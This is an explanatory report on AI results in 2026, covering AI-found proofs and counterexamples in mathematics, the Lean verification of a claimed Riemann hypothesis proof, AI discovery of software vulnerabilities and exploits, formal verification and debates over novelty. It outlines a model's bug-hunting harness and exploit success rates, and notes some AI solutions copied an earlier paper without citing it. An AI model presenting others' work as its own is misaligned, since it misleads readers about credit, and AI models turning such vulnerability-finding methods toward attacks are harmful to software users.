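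Others soon built on the approach. Bloom and three colleagues used related techniques to disprove a version of another old Erdős conjecture about sums and products of real numbers. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), which describes a harness for mathematical research, reports running Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the unit distance problem without internet access. After fifteen rounds of exploration, the system had produced a 22-page draft based on the same central idea.

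### The Jacobian conjecture

The next famous conjecture to be settled was the Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, which a short formula disproved on 19 July. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which compute new coordinates for a point from its old ones by addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks space near each point. If the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map doesn't flatten space near any point. The conjecture said that another polynomial map can always undo such a map, which would mean that no two points could land in the same place.

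Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who later announced the Riemann proof, posted this map of three-dimensional space:

f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere. But as *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) points out, the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). A reader can check both facts by hand, though the determinant takes some algebra.

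Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* that mathematicians had verified the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture by the next morning. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked it in Isabelle, a proof assistant separate from Lean, and note that Lean versions appeared the same day. They report that Alpöge's announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the model Claude Fable with work that led to the counterexample. The formula does not indicate how Claude searched for it.

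People worked out much of the surrounding theory within days. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) credits Gallagher with an infinite family of counterexamples on 20 July and Speyer with a geometric explanation on 23 July. Gao then constructed new examples in higher dimensions, and Claude Fable 5 helped with the proofs. The two-dimensional case remained open.

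### Ten results in August

OpenAI's August release covered ten problems that, according to the company, had seen no progress on their main questions for at least a decade. An internal version of a model called Astra found the solutions. OpenAI published a 249-page manuscript, model-written walkthroughs of the reasoning, and Lean proofs of all ten results. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the Lean proofs did not contain "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing step. Willison took the company's cost estimate to mean less than $2,000 of tokens per problem.

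In the headline result, Astra constructed a group that is not sofic. A group is a collection of symmetries that one can combine and reverse. The rotations of a cube form a finite group, but many groups are infinite. Roughly speaking, a group is sofic if shuffles of a finite deck of cards can imitate any finite part of it as closely as one likes. Mikhail Gromov introduced the idea in 1999, and for 27 years nobody knew whether every group was sofic.

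Another result settled Erdős Problem 183, about colouring networks. If every pair of points is joined by a line in one of *k* colours, a triangle of a single colour must appear once there are enough points. Two colours require 6 points and three colours require 17. Mathematicians wanted to know whether the required number grows at most exponentially with the number of colours, meaning that each new colour multiplies it by no more than some fixed amount on average. Astra proved that it grows faster.

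The release also included, according to OpenAI, SiliconANGLE and The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*:

- a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture, which said that certain groups could be recovered from algebraic objects built out of them;
- a proof of Ehrhart's volume conjecture, about how large a convex shape can be if its centre of mass is the only grid point inside it;
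- the first improvement since 1978 to the general upper bound on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space;
- a proof that it is hard even to approximate the closest vector problem, a question about grids that matters for cryptography designed to resist quantum computers;
- solutions to Erdős Problems 146 and 180, on how many connections a network can have while avoiding particular patterns.

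### Navier–Stokes

On 8 September, OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid's velocity and pressure change over time. They break down if a smooth three-dimensional flow develops a singularity, a place where the solution stops being smooth after a finite time.

A proof of any one of four statements would solve the Clay Mathematics Institute's official problem. Two of them say that smooth flows without an outside force always stay smooth, either in infinite space or in a space that repeats at regular intervals. The other two say that a flow can break down, one for each kind of space, and they allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. De Toffoli and Duede report that OpenAI's answer is that a singularity can form, which means that a flow can break down. That answer alone doesn't determine which kind of space the flow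 occupies or whether it needs an outside force.

OpenAI released its agents' solution as a Lean proof, along with a manuscript that explains the argument in ordinary mathematical language. The announcement started a dispute about how to divide credit between the agents and the mathematicians involved.

### Hundreds of results in October

The batch of 6 October was far larger. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) counts 377 results, while Leech and colleagues report 372. One of them, the proof about Hilbert's tenth problem, extends a 1970 result about whole numbers to fractions.

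On 20 November, Aaronson noted that nobody had yet needed to retract an AI result that came with a Lean proof, while several results without one had failed. Human experts have also worked through the most important October result, which concerns the Riemann hypothesis.

### What the Riemann hypothesis says

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger. Near a large number *x*, about one number in ln *x* is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up 1/ln *x* for every whole number from 2 to a million gives a prediction of about 78,630 primes. There are 78,498, so the prediction is off by roughly 130. The Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that, however far one counts, the error never gets much larger than the square root of the number reached, which is 1,000 for a count to a million.

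Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859 in terms of the zeta function:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

The sum is finite when *s* is greater than 1, and it then equals a product with one factor for each prime, so the function encodes where the primes are. Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part, and look for its zeros, the values of *s* at which it equals zero. Some zeros are easy to find, at −2, −4, −6 and so on. All the others have a real part between 0 and 1. The hypothesis is that this real part is always exactly 1/2, which would put all of these zeros on one vertical line, called the critical line.

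Each of these zeros adds a kind of wave to the count of primes. A zero with real part 1/2 adds a wave that grows roughly like √*n*, while one with a larger real part would add a wave that eventually becomes much bigger. A single zero off the line would therefore allow the count of primes to differ from its expected value by more than the hypothesis permits.

Anthropic asked a research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis in the summer. The model failed to prove it, but raised a lower bound in a related question about the zeros from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. Alpöge and Ralph Furman reviewed the work, and Anthropic says that another employee and Claude produced a Lean version of the proof. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*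 judged that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution.

OpenAI's October result, which mathematicians call the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, was a much bigger step. It shows that no zero lies more than 3/8 from the critical line, so the real parts must be between 1/8 and 7/8. Before then, nobody had ruled out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 0 or 1. The result limits the error in counting primes up to *n* to roughly *n*^(7/8). For *n* = 10¹⁶ that is about 10¹⁴, while the full hypothesis gives about 10⁸, ignoring smaller factors in both cases. Even so, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University told Quanta Magazine that "the vast majority of consequences of RH already follow from quasi-RH". The proof relied partly on techniques that Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn had pioneered, and both were among the number theorists who worked to understand it.

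### The proof of 20 November

In a four-page note on 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis. He released the proof only as Lean source code, with no accompanying paper (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The code runs to 17.4 million lines, about eight times the length of mathlib.

Mowshowitz summarizes the note's timeline, which runs from 6 October, when OpenAI released a result, to 16 November. Alpöge and Claude began with Stepanov's method, which proves a version of the hypothesis for function fields, where polynomials play the role of whole numbers. The method relies on counting some zeros several times, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge describes combining two ideas in a simplified setting and guiding the work towards a similar situation for the real problem. After that, Alpöge writes, "Claude far outpaced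 me near the finish line." One of Claude's suggestions was to imitate the repeated counting with a chain of theta lifts, operations that carry highly symmetric functions from one setting to another. The chain would need √X lifts to handle a sum over primes up to X.

Reading the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis at one line per second, without sleeping, would take about 200 days, so mathematicians relied on computers to check it. The Lean and mathlib communities declared their full confidence in the proof the next day. They based this on four questions that Buzzard had published nine days earlier (KIberblick, *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis*, 2026), so nobody had designed the questions around this proof. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers them in turn.

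1. **Is the statement correct?** Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Alpöge's theorem uses the definition of the hypothesis in mathlib, which specialists had already vetted. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had reported a formal statement of the hypothesis more than a year before the proof.
2. **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people built the library without errors and got the same exported proof.
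3. **Does the code prove that statement?** A library can contain a theorem with the right name but a different meaning. Volunteers put the official statement in a separate file that used only mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.
4. **Is the proof valid?** Several programs, in different programming languages, checked every step of the exported proof. They worked on a file of plain data, so malicious code in the original source could not interfere with them.

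Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, kept a public log of one set of checks. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, helped run them, but the verdicts came from the checking programs. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that the copies of mathlib's files were identical to the official ones. Lean lets people add their own assumptions, called axioms, so a proof could simply assume what it was supposed to show. The checks also found that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms, which much of mathlib uses too.

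Older versions of two checkers could not process one kind of definition in the proof and returned no verdict, but a newer version of one of them accepted the whole proof in just over three minutes. Another checker reached its step limit on five files and passed them after Sutherland raised the limit. Lean's own kernel was still checking the exported proof that evening, but the next day's statement listed it among the programs that had checked the proof.

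These precautions remove most of the worry about bugs in the kernel, since several separately written programs would have to contain the same mistake. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, also come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem if standard set theory is sound. The 17 million lines therefore establish the Riemann hypothesis about as securely as anyone has established a theorem of this size. They don't give an explanation that people can follow, and on 22 November KIberblick wrote that nobody had yet understood the proof.

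The library also contains a proof of the corresponding statement for all Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe how primes are spread among sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13, ... Alpöge calls this statement the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis and expects that, with more time, the method will also prove a broader version, the Extended Riemann Hypothesis.

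## What AI systems have found in software

A vulnerability is a flaw that someone could use to make a program do something its owner doesn't want, such as crash, reveal private data or obey a stranger's commands. Looking for one is a bit like looking for a counterexample in mathematics. The search may take a long time, but one input that crashes the program proves that the flaw exists, much as a formula that anyone could check disproved the Jacobian conjecture.

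Bugs can survive for decades in code that many people have read and tested, often because only an unusual combination of circumstances triggers them. FFmpeg, a library that many online services use to process video, contained one for 16 years. The code treats each frame as a set of slices and keeps a table of which slice each part of the frame belongs to. One number in the table means "no slice yet". A real slice could get the same number, but only in a frame with tens of thousands of slices, and ordinary videos use a handful. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that the mistake entered the code in 2003 and became a vulnerability in 2010, when programmers reorganized the code. Fuzzers and human reviewers missed it until Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found it in 2026.

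A bug's age is only a rough guide to how hard it is to find. Some old bugs are subtle, while others may have lasted because nobody with the right skills had looked closely at the relevant code.

### Fuzzers as a baseline

Fuzzers, which don't reason, have found many thousands of bugs, so a long list of bugs is weak evidence of reasoning, however serious the bugs are. Bugs that fuzzers kept missing are more informative.

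The FFmpeg bug suggests why a fuzzer might miss a bug that a reader of the code could find. Researchers had fed the library millions of generated videos. But a frame with 2,000 slices mostly runs the same code as a frame with 1,000, so a fuzzer gets little sign that it is approaching the bug. A person or a model reading the source can see that one number has two meanings and consider what would happen if the program confused them. Firefox had a similar bug, which appeared only in web pages with extremely long tables. Fuzzers missed it for years, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026).

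Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* says that elite security researchers find bugs that fuzzers can't, "largely by reasoning through the source ...", and that computers were completely incapable of this a few months earlier. It also says that some parts of a program are harder to fuzz than others. Some of the bugs that fuzzers missed may therefore be simple ones in places that fuzzers rarely reach.

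### How a model looks for a bug

Carlini and colleagues put each program and its source code in an isolated environment and gave Claude a short prompt asking it to find a vulnerability. The search then went roughly as follows.

1. Claude scored every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. A file that only defined a few constants would score 1, and one that processed raw data from the internet would score 5.
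2. Separate copies of the model each took a file, starting with the highest scores. Each copy read the code and guessed at an assumption that might fail, for example that a certain number always stays within a certain range.
3. The copy ran the program to test its guess, adding debugging code if it needed to, and then confirmed, revised or dropped the guess.
4. It reported either that it had found nothing or that it had found a bug, with an input to demonstrate it.
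5. A final copy read the report and judged whether the bug was real and important.

Most of these bugs were memory errors, which a tool called AddressSanitizer detects very reliably. Fuzzers also use this tool to tell when an input has triggered a bug, so the two methods differ mainly in how they produce inputs. A fuzzer mostly makes random changes to old inputs, while the model writes an input to test a particular idea about the code.

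The ability to run tests has made the reports far more trustworthy. Mozilla had asked older models such as GPT-4 to find bugs just by reading code, but gave up because of too many false alarms. When Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 bugs that Claude Opus 4.6 had found with a harness like the one above, all were real. Mozilla then built its own harness on top of its fuzzing infrastructure.

A model can also propose the rules that a program should obey. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues built an agent that infers general properties from code and checks them against many generated inputs, described in *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*. A property might be that sorting a list twice gives the same result as sorting it once. The agent found bugs in NumPy, SciPy and Pandas, which are among the most widely used Python packages. The team had to check the findings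 extensively by hand, because an apparent violation may only mean that the model got the rule wrong. Logic bugs raise the same difficulty, and Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares ways of looking for them.

### A flaw from 1998

The oldest bug that Carlini and colleagues describe was in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It had been there for 27 years, in code that tracks which pieces of data have arrived over a network connection.

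The flaw combined two mistakes. The code checked one end of a range of numbers but not the other, which was normally harmless. Elsewhere, the machine would crash if a number was both below one limit and above another, higher limit. This is impossible in ordinary arithmetic, but computers store these numbers in a fixed amount of space, so they wrap around like a car's odometer. The missing check let in numbers so far out of range that both comparisons came out true. An attacker could have used this to crash machines remotely.

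Claude had to notice that an apparently harmless omission made a seemingly impossible condition possible. This looks much more like a chain of inference than a lucky input. Finding the bug also took a lot of searching. Anthropic ran its harness on OpenBSD about a thousand times, for a total of under $20,000, and got several dozen other findings. The run that found this bug cost less than $50, but as Carlini and colleagues point out, nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

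### The record in 2026

By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in open-source libraries, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). In April, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands more, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Developers had fixed fewer than 1% of them, so the company withheld most of the details.

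By then, security contractors had reviewed 198 of the reports. They agreed exactly with Claude's severity rating in 89% of cases and were within one level of it in 98%. These reports may not be typical, because Anthropic sends the most severe ones for review first.

Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found, which had 7,349 entries in early November. If the developers of the affected software haven't yet heard about a flaw, the ledger gives only a date and a cryptographic hash. The hash works like a fingerprint of the report, so once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check that they match the hash it listed earlier. The date comes from Anthropic's own records and may be earlier than the listing. The total is not a count of confirmed bugs, because a hash can't show that a report is correct, and *About this dashboard* says that Anthropic sometimes withdraws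 entries.

The people who maintain the software are a better source, since they have to fix the bugs. Firefox was a hard test because it is complex and among the best-tested open-source projects, which is partly why Anthropic had chosen it for earlier experiments. Version 150, released in April, fixed 271 bugs that Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low.

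Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs that month, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. AI models working in Mozilla's harness found at least about 340 of them, while Mozilla itself found fewer than 40 through fuzzing and other methods. The difference in ability is smaller than the jump suggests, because the models were working through a backlog built up over many years and Mozilla was putting far more effort into the search. More than 100 people contributed code.

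Mozilla gives a high rating to certain kinds of memory error without checking whether anyone could exploit them, and an attacker would usually have to combine several bugs to get past the browser's defences and take over a computer. According to the harness's logs, Claude repeatedly tried one way of escaping from the browser's protected area, but failed because Mozilla had blocked it after earlier reports from human researchers.

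Mozilla's developers say they have found no category of vulnerability that humans can find and the model can't. They also say they haven't seen it find a bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. Matching the best people is a high standard, but these reports don't suggest that the model has abilities beyond theirs.

Microsoft's engineers were also more impressed by the number of bugs than by their difficulty. Slides and a recording from an internal meeting in May, obtained by ProPublica, show that Mythos found 90 "critical" and 141 "important" bugs in April alone in SharePoint, which organizations use to share documents. "They're not profound and exotic, but they're real," the engineering manager Hans Andersen told colleagues, adding that attackers could exploit many of them. Andersen was speaking privately to people who had to fix the bugs, so he had little reason to overstate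 or understate the findings.

The most detailed account from a single maintainer is *Myths in R2Land* (2026), by the main developer of radare2, a toolkit for taking apart compiled programs. The developer, who writes as pancake, had spent years checking radare2's million-plus lines of code with fuzzers and other tools, and earlier in the year had fixed everything that OpenAI's Daybreak programme found. In October, Anthropic's free scanning service sent 372 more reports. Each included a way to reproduce the problem, so pancake could test every one, and found no false positives.

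The repairs that came with the reports were less impressive. According to pancake, they often treated the symptom instead of the cause, overlooked design decisions, or left similar bugs in nearby code. A model can confirm that a bug exists by making the program crash, but it has no comparable way to check whether a repair fits the program's design. When pancake used AI agents to look for related problems, the 372 reports grew to about 1,500 findings, including duplicates and some issues that would require broader redesigns.

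### How much better was Mythos?

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because it considered the model dangerous. Through Project Glasswing, the company let selected organizations use the model to secure their software first. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence. It separates discovering vulnerabilities from developing exploits, which turn known flaws into working attacks.

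The evidence of a jump in AI systems' ability to develop exploits was strong. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure this ability, and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. An earlier test by Carlini and colleagues found a larger gap. Opus 4.6 turned known flaws in part of Firefox into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

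Epoch AI was less sure about discovery. Across 21 organizations, serious vulnerabilities were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits for the model, and more searching finds more bugs even if the model is no better. Earlier models might have found many of the same bugs if somebody had paid for the search. The startup AISLE claims that even small open models can recognize several of the bugs Anthropic showcased.

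Results from curl, a widely used program for transferring data, support this doubt. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability in curl and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found issues "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than earlier tools. Several AI scanners had already checked curl, so few bugs may have been left to find. But radare2 had also been through an AI-assisted clean-up, and Anthropic's scanner still found hundreds of bugs in it.

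An earlier experiment by Carlini and colleagues comes closer to a fair comparison because it ran several models once at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, places where a test can feed data into a program. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes in the two lowest of five severity levels, at least twice as many as Opus 4.6. The same number of runs may not cost the same for each model, so the experiment doesn't quite answer Epoch AI's question about a fixed budget, but it suggests that extra spending was not the whole explanation.

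Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was perhaps as good as an elite security researcher at finding bugs, though earlier models were already very good. Its clearest advantages over them were fewer false alarms and better judgments of severity. Whether Mythos was a large improvement matters less for the argument about reasoning. If earlier models could already find such bugs, the ability is older than Anthropic's announcement implied, but it needs just as much explanation.

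### Where the skill came from

Carlini and colleagues write that they "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities", which they attribute to "general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". Their account supports the view that the models reason generally, because success at finding bugs, like success in mathematics, is stronger evidence of general ability if it didn't come from specialized training.

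People might conclude too much from this statement. It comes straight after the results on exploits, so it applies most clearly to those, although it may well cover bug discovery too. The word "explicitly" also doesn't rule out training on related tasks. A model that has practised fixing faulty programs, with tests to check its fixes, has practised much of what a bug hunter does. Its training text probably includes many descriptions of old vulnerabilities as well. Carlini and colleagues can rule out that Claude had memorized these particular bugs, since nobody had reported them, but it could still have learned what such bugs usually look like.

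Only Anthropic knows what Mythos Preview was trained on, and it has an interest in describing its model as general. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus found it "telling that the report says very little about overall capabilities" and quoted a commentator who thought that the test conditions and the role of humans were unclear. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview found nearly all the vulnerabilities without human steering, though people chose the software and built the harness.

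### Proving that a program won't crash

Formal verification connects the work on proofs with the work on bugs. A test shows what a program does with one input, while a formal proof can cover every possible input. A computer can check that proof, just as Lean checks the proof of a theorem. Until recently, writing such a proof for a single program took experts years.

In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported a much larger effort by Anthropic and the company Theorem on 123 open-source libraries that Google's OSS-Fuzz project already tests with fuzzers. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points and inputs smaller than 64 MB. For each entry point, Claude proved that the compiled program would always finish normally, with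 no crash, memory error or failed internal check. No amount of testing could establish the same thing, because the number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits.

Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) puts the total length of the proofs at 180 million lines, about ten times the length of the Riemann proof. They are written in the language of Rocq, another proof checker. *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), from the Russian technology site OpenNET, reports about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or roughly 33 lines per instruction. Much of that is probably routine, so the length doesn't show how much ingenuity the proofs required.

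Trying to prove that a program is safe can also reveal where it is unsafe. Suppose a program reads a number *n* from a file and then copies *n* bytes into a space that holds 100 bytes. To prove that this never causes a memory error, Claude must prove that *n* is at most 100. This is easy if earlier code rejects larger numbers. If no code does, the statement is false and any valid attempt to prove it will get stuck. The point where it gets stuck indicates what kind of file would cause the error, in this case one where *n* is greater than 100.

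OpenNET reports that Claude used this method to find and prepare fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading structured text. The comparison with fuzzers is unusually direct because Claude's specifications came from the existing fuzz tests, so a fuzzer running the same tests could in principle have triggered many of the same failures. Reusing those tests also made Claude's task easier, because people had already decided where to start and what counted as a failure.

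Category Labs reports that using mathematical proofs to verify important parts of the Monad blockchain uncovered bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had missed when searching for them directly, even on a high-effort setting.

A checked proof covers only the statement and the model of the computer that somebody wrote down. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Opus 5.5 translate a piece of Anthropic's software into formal languages. A couple of short prompts produced 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real but say the exercise didn't establish that the code was correct. They argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make. Their company works in formal verification, so they have a stake in this, but the point is sound.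 *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an example in which a fuzzer, run on a verified data-compression program, found a memory error in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that the program needed to run.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

*A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) applies similar methods to cryptographic code that companies already use. Its tools translate the code into Lean, and AI provers then try to prove that the code meets its specification. One of the provers was Aristotle, which Barreto had used on Erdős Problem 728. A proof of this kind can rule out mistakes in the code, but not weaknesses in the cryptographic scheme itself.

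In early December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that they had found weaknesses in cryptography through their research. Such discoveries fall between a theorem and a software bug. Whether a scheme can be broken is a mathematical question, and a break may involve no programming error, but it can expose the same data as a software bug. The companies said in a joint statement that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and that they had restricted access to the findings. Until they publish more, outsiders can't judge how original the work was or how much of it the models did.

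## New ideas or recombined old ones

Even when a proof is public, people disagree about how original it is, partly because "new" can mean several things. A theorem can be new even if every technique in its proof is old. A system can also work out a result that was published decades ago without drawing on the earlier publication, and that would still be reasoning. Novelty matters to the dispute because it limits what the system could have copied.

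### Four grades of novelty

Compare a result with everything people had published before the model found it. It then has one of four grades.

1. In print: somebody had already published a solution to the same problem.
2. Familiar technique: the problem was unsolved, but people had used the technique on problems of the same kind.
3. Imported technique: the technique existed in a distant field, but nobody had used it on this kind of problem.
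4. New method: the solution depends on a technique or concept that nobody had published.

A proof's grade for novelty depends on how specifically its technique is described. Thousands of proofs "assume the opposite and look for a contradiction," but a sufficiently detailed description fits only one proof. A sensible level of detail is the one at which specialists name and cite techniques. Different parts of a long proof can also have different grades.

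In 2025, OpenAI too eagerly announced solutions to ten Erdős problems that already had solutions in print. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* recounts that a 1981 paper had likewise solved Problem 1089 in an offhand remark. By February 2026, AI tools had helped move about 100 Erdős problems into the "solved" column, mostly by finding papers that already contained solutions.

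A clear example of AI reusing a known technique comes from *First Proof* (2026), a project in which mathematicians test AI on problems they have solved but not published. For the second batch, the organizers gave ten problems to four AI systems. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that three systems solved a problem in discrete geometry by adapting a proof that the problem's author had already published for a similar problem. Several of the solutions followed the earlier paper line by line and reused its terms and labels without citing it. But one system solved a problem about random processes with an approach that differed from the human solution and impressed the referees.

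The unit distance construction used an imported technique, applying class field towers to a question about points in the plane. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, found several more imported techniques in a survey of 38 of the 372 groups of papers in OpenAI's October release. One proof shows that Thompson's group F, a much-studied infinite group, is not amenable. A group is amenable, roughly, if one can take fair averages over it. The proof borrows a 1983 theorem by Benyamini and Sternfeld about a map of an infinite-dimensional ball that moves every point by at least some fixed distance. It assigns a point of the ball to each element in a finite piece of the group by applying the map to an average of points assigned to other elements. If the group were amenable, these averages would have to agree, and the map would then barely move some point, which contradicts the theorem.

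Xie also found that some of the model's techniques had no precedent in the literature. One is a lemma about how fixing some of a logical circuit's inputs simplifies it. The model used the lemma to show that certain three-layer circuits must be very large, and Xie reports using it to get a similar result for any fixed number of layers. This use beyond the original problem is good evidence that the method is new. However, Xie found no new foundational theory on the scale of motives or perfectoid spaces, frameworks that mathematicians have used on many different problems.

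These verdicts are provisional. Claude Fable 5.1 made the initial novelty assessments, some without a fresh literature search, and "new" means only that it found no precedent.

Some famous results are hard to classify as new ideas or recombined old ones. The formula that disproved the Jacobian conjecture doesn't show what method produced it. The full Riemann proof is even harder to classify because nobody understands it yet. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

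### The argument from old techniques

Sceptics often argue roughly as follows.

1. AI systems solved these problems with techniques that were in their training data.
2. Reusing known techniques is not reasoning.
3. The solutions therefore don't show that the systems reason.

Good evidence supports the first premise, at least for the ingredients. Alon and colleagues trace most of the unit distance proof to earlier work. For example, number theorists had used class field towers to build error-correcting codes and sphere packings, and Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had combined prime factors in a similar way. Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the nine mathematicians, objected that the model's paper did not properly cite such precursors. In the October release, a paper on the equations of charged particles never mentions closely related work by Cheverry and Ibrahim, but the summary of the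 model's reasoning cites it six times, according to Xie. In May, Castelvecchi wrote in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (2026) that the systems were "still mostly rehashing techniques" from the literature.

Experts were sometimes less impressed once they had read a proof. Thomas Bloom's surprise at the unit distance result "was dampened slightly" when he learned that it was a counterexample, and further when he saw that it generalized Erdős's own grid. Wood believed that a group of suitable experts looking for a counterexample could have found one in about the time they spent studying the model's.

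But a solution can look much easier in hindsight. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had tried to build a counterexample from number systems and failed. He had thought of letting the systems grow, as the model did, but found that "a very scary dynamic". Will Sawin explained that the idea was unattractive because, in any fixed number system, the natural construction gives essentially the bound that Erdős already had, so there was no sign that changing systems would help. Arul Shankar concluded that current models can have "original ingenious ideas".

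Timothy Gowers suggested a way to make such judgements less subjective. If an expert could reconstruct a proof in time *t* after receiving *k* bits of hints, then without the hints the expert could try every possible sequence of them, so the difficulty is roughly 2^*k* + *t*. The number of possible sequences grows from about a million at twenty bits to about a billion billion at sixty. For the unit distance problem, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample, which takes one bit but counts for more because nearly everyone expected a proof. Gowers guessed that the whole sequence would be fairly short, and much shorter than for Guth and Katz's celebrated proof about distinct distances, though nobody has measured either one. He also expected AI to soon solve problems that people would struggle to dismiss as easier than they had seemed.

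The second premise, that reusing known ideas rules out reasoning, is much weaker. Venkatesh had used an infinite sequence of number fields to pack spheres, and Hendrik Lenstra had used class field towers to construct codes. Both applied known mathematics in a new setting, and nobody concludes that they weren't reasoning. If the premise were true, most published mathematics would not count as reasoning, and neither would a student's use of induction to tile a chessboard.

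The security expert Bruce Schneier and a co-author make a more careful case in *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026), an essay from August. They put AI's mathematical advances into two categories:

- counterexamples to statements that people had been trying to prove;
- novel applications of known techniques that experts either didn't know or didn't think of using.

The unit distance result belongs to both categories. Schneier and his co-author accept that choosing a direction and spotting an unexpected connection are forms of creativity, but they had not seen an AI develop "a substantial new conceptual framework" to solve a problem.

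The October results came later, and some of the devices in them go beyond applying known techniques. Xie's survey found no new framework either, though it covered only a tenth of the release. Few mathematicians ever create a framework, so the absence of one is weak evidence against reasoning. The absence matters more for predictions such as Tsimerman's, that AI will be superhuman at mathematics within a few years, including at proposing definitions and conjectures. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) argues that correct proofs alone don't justify that prediction.

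### Approximate retrieval

Subbarao Kambhampati offers a better replacement for the second premise, based on how a model reuses old material. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) describes the talent of language models as "a form of universal approximate retrieval". Unlike a database, which returns a stored record exactly, a language model rebuilds a probable continuation word by word, so its output may match nothing it has read. An answer can therefore be new even though the model followed no procedure that would make it reliably correct.

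Kambhampati has since extended the idea to reasoning models. As Quanta Magazine presents it, the process works roughly like this:

1. From its training text, the model absorbs a vast number of worked examples as numerical patterns, which encode how pieces of text resemble one another.
2. When it meets a problem, it writes intermediate text. This makes useful fragments more likely to come up, much as mumbling can jog a person's memory, and the words need not describe real steps.
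3. The model stitches the fragments into a plausible solution.
4. In verifiable domains, a checker can then test the result, both in training and in use.

Kambhampati calls this a working hypothesis and places the process between pattern matching and reasoning, closer to pattern matching. In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) therefore warn researchers not to assume that the intermediate text shows how the model thinks.

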